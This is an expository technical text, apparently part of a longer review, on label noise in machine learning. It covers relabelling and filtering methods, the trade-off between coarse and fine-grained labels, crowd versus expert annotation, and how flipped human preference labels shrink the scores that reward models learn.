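Training further on the verified labels alone improved results on common classes but lowered the average across classes, because many classes had too few verified examples and the classifier overfitted to them. The cleaning network improved both. It helped most in classes where 20 to 80% of the labels were wrong, since these gave it enough correct and incorrect examples to compare. The original labels came from a machine, so these results don't show how well the method would correct human labels.

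*CheXbert* learns corrections in two rounds of training. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) built it to label chest X-ray reports with 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. An existing labeller did this by searching the reports for keywords and applying handwritten rules. The team first trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on that labeller's output for 190,460 reports, and then on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled. The test set was 687 reports from a different collection, with one radiologist's labels as the gold labels.

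| Labeller | F1, averaged over 14 findings |
|---|---|
| BERT trained only on the radiologists' labels | 0.705 |
| Rule-based labeller | 0.743 |
| BERT trained only on the rule-based labeller's output | 0.755 |
| BERT trained on that output, then on the radiologists' labels | 0.775 |
| CheXbert | 0.798 |
| A second radiologist | 0.805 |

The final version, CheXbert, started from a BERT model further pretrained on medical text. Its radiologist-labelled reports included copies reworded by translating them into German and back. CheXbert beat the rule-based labeller by 0.055 (95% confidence interval 0.039 to 0.070), and the largest gain was 0.151, for pneumonia.

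BERT trained only on the rules' output did slightly better than the rules. It recognised misspellings they missed, such as "cariomegaly", but got only eight more labels right in a test set of more than 9,600. Rules make the same mistake each time a phrase appears, so a model can average out few of their errors. Most of the improvement came from further training on the radiologists' labels, after which CheXbert correctly interpreted "interval removal of PICC lines" to mean that the lines were no longer there.

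CheXbert's F1 is 0.007 lower than the second radiologist's, but CheXbert assigned 118 more individual labels correctly. Both comparisons treat a single radiologist's labels as the truth, so they measure agreement with that person.

### Dropping, down-weighting or relabelling

With two classes, as in preference pairs, flipping every flagged label improves the data only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. If two thirds of 300 flagged labels are wrong, flipping them all fixes 200 and breaks 100. Nahum and colleagues tried both flipping and removing confidently contradicted training labels, and improved the resulting models by up to 4%.

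When there are many classes, a label and the model's suggested replacement can both be wrong. Northcutt and colleagues had crowdworkers check 5,440 ImageNet labels flagged as possible errors. The crowdworkers upheld the original label for 46% and preferred the model's suggestion for 26%. For most of the rest, they thought both labels fitted, thought neither did, or couldn't agree. Automatic relabelling would therefore have introduced more errors than it fixed. When so many flags are wrong, it is better to have people check them, especially in a test set, where automatic corrections can also favour models similar to the one that made them.

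Dropping items is simple and makes sense when data is plentiful, but it can nearly eliminate a rare class. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items belong to a rare class, and three annotators are each right on 60% of the rare items and 90% of the common ones. A filter that requires unanimity keeps 693 of the 950 common items with the correct label, but only 11 of the 50 rare ones. Another three rare items stay in the data with a unanimous wrong label. The ratio of common to rare examples rises from 19:1 to about 64:1. Weighting each kept rare item by about 4.6 and each common one by 1.4 would restore the balance, but the rare class would still consist of the 11 examples that were easiest to recognise.

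Overall accuracy can hide this damage. Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on Amazon reviews, 79% of which had five stars. They added flagged reviews to the training set until an estimated 24% of its labels were wrong. Removing the probable errors then raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.8%. But that score depends mostly on five-star reviews, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on the rarer ratings.

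Down-weighting doubtful items is a compromise between keeping and removing them. An item whose label has a 30% chance of being right can count as 0.3 of an item, so a doubtful example of a rare class keeps some influence. However, the weights depend on accurate probabilities, and models are often least certain about rare classes. A project can also discard a suspicious label and keep the item. Divide-Mix, the method that beat both single annotators and the majority vote in the CIFAR-10 case, does this. For rare classes, where each correct example is hard to replace, the safest use of a small labelling budget is probably to have experts relabel the doubtful items.

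## Coarse, fine-grained and expert labels compared

A project can also get more reliable labels by asking annotators an easier question or hiring annotators who know more. People agree more often on whether a comment is toxic than on which of ten kinds of abuse it contains. But a correct coarse label carries less information than a correct fine one, so coarser categories help only if the gain in annotator accuracy makes up for the lost detail.

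### How much information a label carries

Mutual information, which gave the worth of a noisy digit label earlier, puts coarse and fine labels on one scale. If K classes are equally common, a label is right with probability a, and errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the label carries

I = ln K + a ln a + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(K − 1))

A two-way label that is right 95% of the time carries 0.49 nats of information. A four-way label carries about as much when it is right 72.5% of the time, and a ten-way label when it is right 49% of the time.

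The three labels still differ in usefulness. Suppose a moderation team sorts comments into threats, insults, jokes and complaints, and removes the threats and insults. If annotators are 72.5% accurate and their errors are evenly spread, they label 9% of threats as insults, which does no harm because the team removes both. They label another 18% as jokes or complaints, and those threats stay online.

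| | Four-way labels | The same labels merged into "remove" and "keep" | A direct "remove or keep?" question, answered with 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 81.7% | 95% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 55% | 70% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Information about the kind of comment | 0.50 nats | 0.22 nats | 0.49 nats |
| Information about whether to remove it | 0.22 nats | 0.22 nats | 0.49 nats |

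Merging the labels raises raw agreement by 15 points, but kappa stays the same and more than half of the information is lost. A merged label contains no information that the fine label lacked. The team gains from coarse labels only if annotators answer the coarse question better when asked it directly, or if the team uses agreement on the merged labels to filter the data.

The result changes if annotators confuse labels only within each group, mistaking threats for insults but never for jokes. The merged labels are then 100% correct, and the four-way labels carry 0.80 nats, of which 0.69 concern the removal decision. Asking the coarser question would lose the other 0.11 nats and gain nothing.

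### Grouping word senses

Linguists met this problem when they labelled which meaning of a word a sentence uses. WordNet, the database of English words that Hollink and colleagues also used, makes very fine distinctions between meanings. In *Making fine-grained and coarse-grained sense distinctions, both manually and automatically*, Palmer, Dang and Fellbaum (2006) studied 29 verbs with an average of about 16 senses each. Two trained annotators chose the same sense 71% of the time. Other people had grouped related senses, and agreement rose to 82% when any two senses from the same group counted as a match. The accuracy of the team's own disambiguation system rose from 62.5% to 71.7% when it was scored by group.

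The annotators gained 11 points without anyone changing a label, which shows that many confusions are between closely related senses. This gain isn't evidence that coarser labels would train a better system.

OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text, went further and had annotators choose between coarser senses directly. Linguists grouped WordNet's senses and wrote down the criteria for each group, as Hovy, Marcus and colleagues (2006) explain in *OntoNotes*. One group for "drive", for example, covers operating or travelling in a vehicle ("drive a truck", "drive to school"), and another covers forcing something into a position or state ("drive a nail", "he drives me mad"). Two people then labelled 50 sample sentences. If they agreed on fewer than 90%, the linguists revised the groups and repeated the test. Only words that reached 90% agreement went on to full annotation.

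Annotators worked at least three times as fast with the grouped senses. A system trained on the new labels chose the right verb sense 86.3% of the time, 10% higher than the same researchers' earlier result on ungrouped senses. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because choosing among a few broad senses is easier than choosing among WordNet's 22 for "drive". A fairer test would train one system on fine senses and another on groups, and score both on groups.

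The 90% figure is also uncertain because 50 sentences are a small sample. Two annotators who would agree on 85% of all sentences for a word would still reach 90% on the sample about one time in five, and each revision gives the word another chance to pass by luck. Measuring agreement also doesn't detect errors that both annotators make. Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008), in a later paper also titled *OntoNotes*, used a disambiguation system to look for labels on which annotators agreed but were wrong.

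### Propaganda techniques and counselling messages

Coarser categories helped much less in a study of propaganda. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) gave three annotators 355 tweets that an earlier project had identified as propaganda. For each tweet, the annotators chose one of three broad categories, such as emotional appeals, and then one of 14 techniques, such as flag-waving or appeal to fear. The table adds the agreement we would expect if annotators picked categories uniformly at random.

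| | Three categories | Fourteen techniques |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three agree | 88% | 48% |
| Expected from random choices | 78% | 20% |
| All three agree | 28% | 8% |
| Expected from random choices | 11% | 0.5% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Agreement is poor at both levels after correcting for chance. The 88% is weak evidence of agreement because, with only three options, at least two of three people will usually match even if they choose at random.

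Having to choose the most prominent technique in each tweet was probably a bigger problem for annotators than the number of categories. A language model found three or more propagandistic passages in about two thirds of the tweets, so a tweet could fit several techniques. Letting annotators label each passage separately would address this problem directly, whereas broader categories only hide part of it.

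In a second round, Sahitaj and colleagues showed annotators the passages that the language model had found, with its suggested technique for each. At least two of the three annotators now agreed on 97% of broad categories and 90% of techniques, alpha rose to about 0.6 for both, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 seconds to 41. But all the annotators saw the same suggestions, so they may have agreed more only because they followed the model. This round also used a different sample of tweets and replaced one annotator. Without gold labels, we can't tell whether the labels became more accurate.

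Annotators can also be reliable with very fine categories. *OnCoCo 1.0* (Albrecht, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) divided online counselling messages into 66 types, and pairs of trained annotators reached an average kappa of 0.84. The team had refined the categories over several rounds, merging those that were too similar. An earlier counselling dataset had dropped a much simpler set of subcategories because annotators disagreed too much. However, the OnCoCo team wrote the messages itself, using real conversations as models, so they are probably clearer examples of their types than what clients and counsellors actually write, which would make them easier to label.

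Albrecht and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.88 between their best model and the gold labels on 556 messages, but this is weak evidence that the model outperforms human annotators. Kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so the model must have labelled at least 88% of those messages correctly, compared with only 79% in cross-validation. Either the 556 messages were unusually easy or the model had already seen some of them in training.

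### Training on finer labels than the task needs

Finer labels can train a better model even when a decision has only two outcomes. Guan and colleagues tested this on the retinal photographs that doctors had graded from 1 to 5. In practice, the main decision is whether to refer the patient, which is necessary if the disease is at least moderate. The researchers trained one network on that two-way label and another on all five grades, then scored both on the two-way decision.

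| Measured on the two-way decision | Trained on two classes | Trained on five grades |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95.58% | 97.11% |
| Error rate | 11.27% | 9.92% |
| Healthy or mild cases correctly cleared when the network catches 97% of referable ones | 63.1% | 79.6% |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen referable image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-referable one. The last row best shows the practical difference. Of 1,000 patients who don't need a referral, the first network would wrongly refer 369 and the second 204.

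The two-way labels here were made by merging the five grades, so the comparison directly tests what merging loses. Based on the share of training images with each grade, an error-free grade would carry about 1.23 nats of information and an error-free two-way label 0.55. The comparison slightly favoured the two-way network, because the researchers tuned it for the two-way decision and tuned the five-grade network for predicting the exact grade.

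In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) found the same effect in ordinary photographs. They trained networks on fine classes such as breeds, converted each prediction to its coarse class, and compared the results with those of networks trained only on coarse classes.

| Task | Coarse classes | Fine classes | Accuracy after coarse training | Accuracy after fine training |
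|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 2 | 10 | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| Dog or cat | 2 | 10 | 92.68% | 94.67% |
| Fruit or vegetable | 2 | 17 | 89.65% | 93.15% |
| Groups of animals | 10 | 50 | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| Groups of animals, plants and objects | 20 | 100 | 85.04% | 85.05% |

In the three two-way tasks, a network trained on fine labels for 40% of the images beat one trained on coarse labels for all of them. Relabelling a small dataset in more detail can therefore help more than collecting more data.

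Chen and colleagues suggest that a network trained on coarse labels learns only the most obvious differences between classes. If every cat in the training set has visible whiskers and no dog does, the network can separate the two by whiskers alone, and it will then fail on a cat whose whiskers are hidden. A network trained to tell a Siamese from a Persian also has to learn features of the ears, fur and face, which help it recognise that cat. This would explain why the benefit of fine-grained labels vanished with 20 coarse classes, since telling those apart already requires many features.

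The benefit of fine labels also depends on how the classes are grouped into coarse ones. Chen and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two arbitrary groups, which could separate similar classes such as cats and dogs. Fine labels then raised accuracy by up to 2.8 points, compared with 0.8 when the groups were animals and vehicles.

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) proved a version of the whiskers argument for a simple two-layer network in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*. When the network is trained on coarse labels and typical images, it learns the features common to a whole class but not the rarer ones that mark its subclasses. It therefore does badly on images where the common features are missing. A network trained on fine labels learns the rarer features too, and does well on those images.

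They also pretrained a larger model on a collection with about ten times as many images as the standard ImageNet, then trained it further on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With 21,843 pretraining classes, the model reached 82.5% accuracy. Merging those classes into 2,281 lowered this to 80.3%, and merging them into 38 lowered it to 72.8%. A model trained without the extra images reached 77.9%, so pretraining on them with only 38 classes reduced accuracy.

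### When fine labels become too noisy or too fine

Chen and colleagues tested how much noise fine labels can tolerate by randomising some of them in the animal-or-vehicle task. A frog could be relabelled as a horse but never as a truck, so every coarse label stayed correct. The advantage of training on fine labels fell from 0.78 points to 0.52 with 1% of labels randomised and 0.13 with 3%. At 10% it became a loss of 0.30 points, and at 30% a loss of 0.70. The break-even point is uncertain, because 0.30 points is only 30 of the 10,000 test images, but the downward trend is consistent.

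This is hard to reconcile with the retinal study, where fine labels helped a lot even though doctors often disagreed about the grade. One likely reason for the difference is that the doctors' disagreements depended on the content of the images. A doctor is more likely to confuse mild disease with moderate disease than with the most severe kind, so the network can learn something about the eye even from a wrong grade, but it learns nothing useful from a frog randomly relabelled as a horse. The animal-or-vehicle task also left little room for improvement, since coarse training already reached 98.4% accuracy.

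Fine classes must also reflect real differences that matter for the task. Hong and colleagues trained networks to sort photographs of living things into 11 broad groups, after pretraining them on the same images with other labels. Biological categories worked best, though as they became finer, errors fell and then rose again. Giving every image its own label produced a very high error rate, and randomly assigned classes did worse than any other way of dividing the images. Clustering the images automatically within each of the 11 groups worked better than clustering them all together.

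### Recovering fine classes from coarse labels

Sometimes a project has only coarse labels but needs fine predictions. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* (Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues, 2023) works out when a model can learn to make fine predictions from coarse labels. It treats a coarse label as a set of fine labels that includes the true one, so "dog" stands for all the breeds. Different annotators can divide the fine labels in different ways.

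Suppose all the dogs in a collection of photographs are huskies, beagles or poodles. Half of the annotators answer "Is it a husky?" and the other half answer "Is it a beagle?" If, among photographs that look alike, the first group says yes 60% of the time and the second group 30%, the remaining 10% must be poodles, even though nobody was asked about poodles. If everyone had answered only the husky question, no amount of data would separate beagles from poodles.

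The general condition compares two possible distributions of fine labels, D₁ and D₂. Let TV be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Coarsening turns them into distributions of coarse labels, C₁ and C₂. Fine classes are learnable if there is some α above 0 such that, for every pair,

TV(C₁, C₂) ≥ α · TV(D₁, D₂)

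α is 1 with fine labels. It is ½ if a dog expert and a cat expert each label half of the photographs and name breeds only for their own animal. It is 0 with the husky question alone, because a collection of beagles and a collection of poodles produce identical answers.

Fotakis and colleagues proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about k⁴/(τ³α²) coarse labels are enough to estimate an average over fine labels to within τ, where k is the number of fine classes. Many learning methods, including the usual way of training neural networks, can work from such averages. Halving α quadruples the number of labels in this guarantee, and doubling k multiplies it by 16. Real projects may need far fewer labels, but the guarantee assumes that every coarse label is correct.

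For a project that can't afford fine labels, this suggests asking different annotators different coarse questions, because some fine classes can't be separated if everyone answers the same question.

### Does having more classes make noise worse?

*More Than a Model* (2025) tests how the number of classes interacts with annotator disagreement. It uses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three people as normal, offensive or hate speech. It compares unanimous labels with majority labels, and the original three classes with a two-class version that merges "offensive" and "hate speech" into "toxic". The best of its five models was ALBERT, a small pretrained language model.

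| | Posts | ALBERT's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, unanimous labels | 13,761 | 0.813 |
| Two classes, majority labels | 20,148 | 0.745 |
| Three classes, unanimous labels | 9,845 | 0.817 |
| Three classes, majority labels | 19,229 | 0.689 |

F1 drops by 0.07 with two classes and by 0.13 with three. The paper concludes that ambiguous labels damage models, and do nearly twice as much damage when the task has more classes.

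But each row has its own test set as well as its own training set. The models trained on unanimous posts were tested only on unanimous posts, which are likely to be easier. The researchers ruled out dataset size as the explanation by cutting the three-class majority data to 9,845 posts, which left F1 at about 0.69. However, the test posts in that check were still a mixture of clear and disputed ones.

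If training on majority labels did no harm, ALBERT would score the same on unanimous posts either way. To produce the scores in the table, it would then need to get about 60% of the disputed posts right with two classes and 56% with three. This rough estimate from the published figures treats F1 as accuracy. Both percentages are plausible for posts where one annotator in three rejected the label. Disputed posts also make up 32% of the two-class majority data but 49% of the three-class data, which alone would cause a larger drop with three classes. Easier test sets could therefore explain the whole result.

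The finding that three classes are as easy as two when labels are unanimous has a similar problem. All three annotators agreed that 3,916 of the posts were toxic but disagreed about the kind of toxicity. These posts are in the two-class unanimous data but not in the three-class data, so the three-class model never had to classify them.

To measure the effect of training labels, the researchers would need to test every model on the same posts. They could also convert the three-class model's predictions to "normal" and "toxic", as Guan and colleagues did with retinal grades, to see whether the finer labels help with the simpler decision.

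The dataset does show that merging classes can keep items that a filter would otherwise remove. Annotators were unanimous on 49% of posts when there were three classes, and on 68% after the two kinds of toxicity were merged. Another 919 posts had one vote for each class and so no majority label. After merging, all 919 have a two-to-one majority for "toxic". A project that only needs to know whether a post is toxic can keep these posts without collecting new labels.

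### How many crowd labels equal one expert label

The number of crowd labels needed to match one expert label depends on whether the labels are for testing or training. Suppose an expert answers a two-way question correctly 95% of the time and crowdworkers 70%, with independent errors. A test label has to be right for its particular item, and matching the expert's accuracy takes a vote among 15 crowdworkers. Training labels can be spread over different items. A crowd label provides 0.082 nats of information and an expert label 0.49, so about six crowd labels on six items provide as much information as one expert label. This agrees with the finding by Khetan and colleagues that labelling more items once usually works better than labelling fewer items many times.

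*Scalable Annotation of Fine-Grained Categories Without Experts* (Gebru, Krause and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost of an expert label at 16 cents, assuming one image a minute at $10 an hour. At that price and the rates above, the crowd in this example would be cheaper than experts for test labels if each crowd label cost less than about 1.1 cents, and for training labels if it cost less than about 2.7 cents.

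More votes won't help on items where most crowdworkers lack the necessary knowledge. Suppose crowdworkers are right 85% of the time on nine tenths of the items but only 30% of the time on the rest, which require training. A majority vote among a very large crowd would be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, so its accuracy would level off at 90%, below the expert's 95%. Real votes also fall short, as in the tweets that Chong and colleagues used to test error detection, where the crowd's majority label for a word's part of speech differed from the expert's 20% of the time.

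Changing the question can sometimes remove the need for expertise. Gebru and colleagues wanted to sort photographs of cars into visually distinct types, which few people can name. They started with 15,213 versions listed on a car website. They showed crowdworkers example images of two versions at a time and asked only whether the cars were the same. If workers matched car 1 with car 2 and car 2 with car 3, but not car 1 with car 3, the system repeated the questions. The answers reduced the list to 2,657 types.

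An expert independently grouped 92 versions of the Honda Accord, and these groups overlapped with the crowd's by 81% on average. The differences workers reported were usually real, and most of their mistakes were subtle differences they missed. The finished dataset of 712,430 images cost about $6,000, compared with an estimated $119,000 for experts. Much of the saving came from using images from advertisements in which sellers had already named the make, model and year, so the crowd didn't have to identify any cars.

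### The same model trained on cheap and careful labels

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of label is to train the same model on each. Several experiments in earlier sections did this, although the careful labels didn't always come from professional experts. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was 5 points more accurate when trained on the original, careful labels than on the crowd's majority labels, but the noise-handling method DivideMix did equally well with either. On Herde and colleagues' dataset of similar-looking animals, gold labels raised accuracy by almost 9 points, and the best methods for modelling annotators closed less than half of that gap.

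Better training methods could thus replace careful labels for cats and trucks, which anyone can recognise, but could only partly replace them for animals that are hard to tell apart. In both cases, the test labels came from the same process as the careful training labels. A model trained on careful labels can learn the biases of that process and score higher on the test without being more accurate.

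A model can also be trained on both cheap and expert labels. CheXbert was trained first on many rule-generated labels and then on a small set by radiologists.

### What adjudication adds

Experts also make errors, but they can remove many of them through adjudication, in which they resolve their disagreements. In an earlier word-sense competition that Palmer and colleagues describe, two teams of lexicographers separately labelled the senses of four words in a set of sentences. Within each team, initial agreement was between 80 and 90%. After each team had settled its disagreements, the two sets of final labels matched on 95.5% of the sentences. This is good evidence that adjudicated labels are more repeatable than individual ones, although four words are a small sample and both teams used the same dictionary, so they could still share its mistakes.

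Adjudication matters most for test sets, where wrong labels distort every comparison. Guan and colleagues, for example, trained on individual doctors' grades and had specialists adjudicate only the much smaller test set.

Adjudicated labels can also be used to compare the network with the doctors it learned from. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time, so by the approximate bound that Xu and colleagues derived, the doctors were right at most about 74% of the time on average. The best network matched the specialists on 79.4% of test images. It may therefore have been more accurate than the average doctor in the training pool, but the two figures may come from different mixtures of images. Only 51% of the training labels were "no disease", compared with 73% in a validation set from the same source as about half of the test images, and healthy eyes may be easier to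 grade. A proper comparison would have individual doctors grade the test images.

### Choosing categories by the decision

*Different Sense Granularities for Different Applications*, by Palmer, Babko-Malaya and Dang, separates the question of which word senses people can distinguish from the question of which senses an application needs them to distinguish. It uses three levels of detail for applications with different needs. The application's needs should be considered first. If two categories always lead to the same action, the test set doesn't need to separate them, but if they lead to different actions, they should stay separate however much merging them would raise agreement. For retinal screening, the test must show whether the network refers the right patients, while a system that plans treatment might need all five grades.

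Training labels finer than the decision requires are worth collecting if annotators can tell the finer classes apart clearly better than chance and the differences are relevant to the decision. The project can then merge the model's predictions after training without losing anything the decision needs, whereas merging the labels before training permanently discards information.

A small pilot can usually settle whether to ask annotators for coarse or fine labels. Some annotators assign coarse labels directly, while others assign fine labels that the project then merges into coarse ones. The project compares both sets with adjudicated labels for the same items. If the direct labels are clearly more accurate, the coarse question is better, provided the gain outweighs the lost detail. If both sets are equally accurate, the fine question provides extra detail, and the only reason to avoid it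 is the time it takes.

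## Noise in human preference comparisons and its effect on reward models

A preference label records only which of two responses an annotator chose, yet annotators often disagree. A reward model can average out much of this disagreement, as a classifier does with random errors in class labels, but it learns smaller score differences than it would from clean labels.

### How often people agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, found that its annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), the source of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data on helpfulness and harmlessness, crowdworkers agreed with the company's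 researchers only about 63% of the time. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023), a test bed for methods that learn from preferences, put human agreement at about 66%.

Some newer datasets report higher agreement. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) also reports about 80%, from a check of roughly 67 pairs of legal answers by annotators using a rubric. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four options. All three agreed on 39% of items and exactly two on 53%, so two annotators agreed about 57% of the time on average. Random guessing would give 25%, so this figure isn't comparable with agreement on a two-way choice.

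By the earlier two-class formula, InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time, a flip rate of about 16%. As before, this assumes that annotators are equally accurate and make independent errors. It also assumes that every pair has a correct answer, which is doubtful.

Suppose nobody makes a mistake, but in every pair 84% of people prefer one response and 16% the other. Two people would then agree 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of the time. Agreement alone can't show whether the 16% are errors or minority opinions.

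People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called a response "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), compared with 34 of the other 46 (74%). The scale included "about the same", so some mismatches may be changes from a preference to a tie.

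### How flips change the learned scores

Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one response answers the question and the other evades it. Annotators prefer the answer in 800 pairs and the evasive response in 200. A reward model that has learned to recognise this difference fits the labels best when it scores the answer ln(800/200) ≈ 1.39 points higher. It then ranks the answer higher in all 1,000 pairs, including the 200 where annotators preferred the evasive response.

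The reward model gives each response a single score, which also helps it average out label noise. If annotators compare every pair among four responses to the same prompt, the model has to fit six labels with four scores. When A beats B and B beats C, the model can't also fit a flipped label that puts C above A.

Let Δ be the better response's true lead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose it with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). If they also flip each label with probability ε, the probability of seeing it as the winner is

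q = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

which is the same equation as for two classes. With enough data, the reward model learns the lead that matches q instead of p:

Δ′ = ln(q / (1 − q))

| True lead | How often the better response wins without flips | Learned lead with 20% flips | Learned lead with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.32 | 0.39 |

When ε is below ½, a positive lead stays positive and a larger lead stays larger. At ½ every learned lead is zero, and above ½ the order reverses. Large leads shrink the most, because even a response that should always lose wins a share ε of its comparisons. The learned lead therefore cannot exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 points when 20% of labels are flipped.

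This uneven shrinkage can change the order of responses that annotators never compared. Suppose that, in true scores, A leads D by 5 points, B leads C by 2 and C leads D by 2, and annotators compare only these three pairs. B therefore leads D by 4, so A is better than B. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the model learns that A leads D by 1.36 and that B leads D by 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.97. It therefore ranks B above A, and collecting more labels on the same three pairs wouldn't help. Labels comparing A with B directly would shift the scores in A's favour.

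Even when the order survives, smaller leads can slow reinforcement learning, as Razin and colleagues found with squeezed scores.

### Accuracy survives longer than confidence

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested reward models of several sizes on four preference datasets, deliberately flipping some of the training labels. Accuracy hardly changed until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped, but over the same range the probability that the models gave to the better response moved towards 50%.

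*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a similar test on HH-RLHF. A reward model built on DeBERTa, a small pretrained language model, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. The model tolerated more noise than these percentages suggest, because some labels were already wrong before the swaps. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong. If exactly 25% were wrong, swapping a random 30% of all labels would leave 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 40% wrong. The test labels come from the same source, so even a perfect model would score well below 100%.

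The average score difference between the two responses fell much sooner. It halved at about 16% flipped labels for DeBERTa and 33% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. By the formula above, a learner with unlimited data would lose half of any lead by the time 25% of labels were flipped, so something else, such as training length, must partly explain Gemma's result.

Stable accuracy can also hide changes in individual rankings. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but its preferred response changed on about 11% of pairs. This suggests that roughly 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two training runs on identical data would probably differ on some pairs too, so the swaps may not have caused all of these changes.

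### Mistakes and close calls

The Bradley-Terry model assigns some probability to an annotator choosing the lower-scoring response. When the scores differ by one point, that probability is 27%. The reward model learns from the frequency of these choices that the gap is one point rather than four, so they are not mistakes.

Im and Li define the two kinds of noise separately. In a mislabelled dataset, each label flips with probability ε, however clear the comparison. In an uncertain dataset, the probability of choosing the better response is

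1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/ω))

where ω sets how uncertain people are. At ω = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and as ω grows, every choice gets closer to a coin toss. Uncertainty of this kind divides every learned lead by ω. At ω = 2, leads of 1 and 4 become 0.5 and 2, so all the scores keep their relative distances and no ranking changes.

Careless mistakes can be distinguished from the disagreement the model predicts on pairs where one response is obviously better. If one response leads by six points, the model predicts that fewer than three annotators in a thousand will prefer the other. If 10% do, almost all of them have made a mistake. When the lead is only 0.2, the model predicts a 45% minority, so a minority of that size is not evidence of carelessness.

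When two responses are close in quality, preference labels can look very noisy even if nobody makes a mistake. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% went against the higher-scoring response. The expected share would be the same if the better response led by about 0.7 points in every pair. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, although the fit was a little looser. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

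Another simulation, in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), tests the effect of near-random labels. The researchers took between 10% and 80% of their pairs and reset the chance of preferring the first response to a random value between 40% and 60%. Choices based on the learned rewards got worse as they changed more pairs. They suggest filtering out ambiguous pairs. But they reset the probabilities without changing the responses, so many of these pairs still had a clear winner that the labels no longer reflected. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether truly close pairs do harm.

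### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can use a training loss that undoes the shrinkage. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives such a loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more likely training has made it. The same correction works for ordinary reward models.

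The usual loss for a pair is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner. The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × (loss for the labelled order) − ε × (loss for the reverse order)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why this works, let L be the loss for the correct order and M the loss for the reverse. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the top of the fraction is (1 − ε)L − εM. With probability ε it is flipped, and the top is (1 − ε)M − εL. In the average of the two, the M terms cancel, which leaves

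(1 − ε)²L − ε²L = (1 − 2ε)L

Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L, the loss that a clean label would have produced.

Suppose the flip rate ε is 20% and the model gives the better response a probability of 80%. The ordinary loss is 0.22 with a correct label and 1.61 with a flipped one. The corrected losses are −0.24 and 2.07, and their average, weighted 80 to 20, is 0.22, which equals the ordinary loss with a correct label. But the correction widens the gap between the two values from 1.39 to 2.31. This multiplies the standard deviation by 1/(1 − 2ε), or 1.67, and the variance by 2.8. At a flip rate of 40%, the correction multiplies the variance by 25.

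Leaving out the division would multiply the loss by a constant, so the same scores would minimise it on a given dataset. Learning would be no easier, because the random variation would be the same size as in the ordinary loss, while the average difference between good and bad scores would be only 1 − 2ε times as large. Either way, Chowdhury and colleagues show that a given guarantee takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean labels, the same factor that appeared earlier for classifiers.

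The researchers tested the loss on film reviews. GPT-2 completed reviews from their openings, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was highest for positive reviews. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward and flipped 40% of the labels. The table gives the average reward of the reviews that each trained model wrote. Label smoothing, a common alternative to the loss, treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε.

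| Method | Clean labels, ordinary loss | 40% flips, ordinary loss | 40% flips, label smoothing | 40% flips, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Label smoothing in effect adds a second round of flips instead of undoing the first, so a true lead of 2 points, which 20% flips reduce to 0.99, falls to 0.56. But it stops the model from becoming very confident about any single label, which may be why it helped the reward model in the table and why *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also found it useful.

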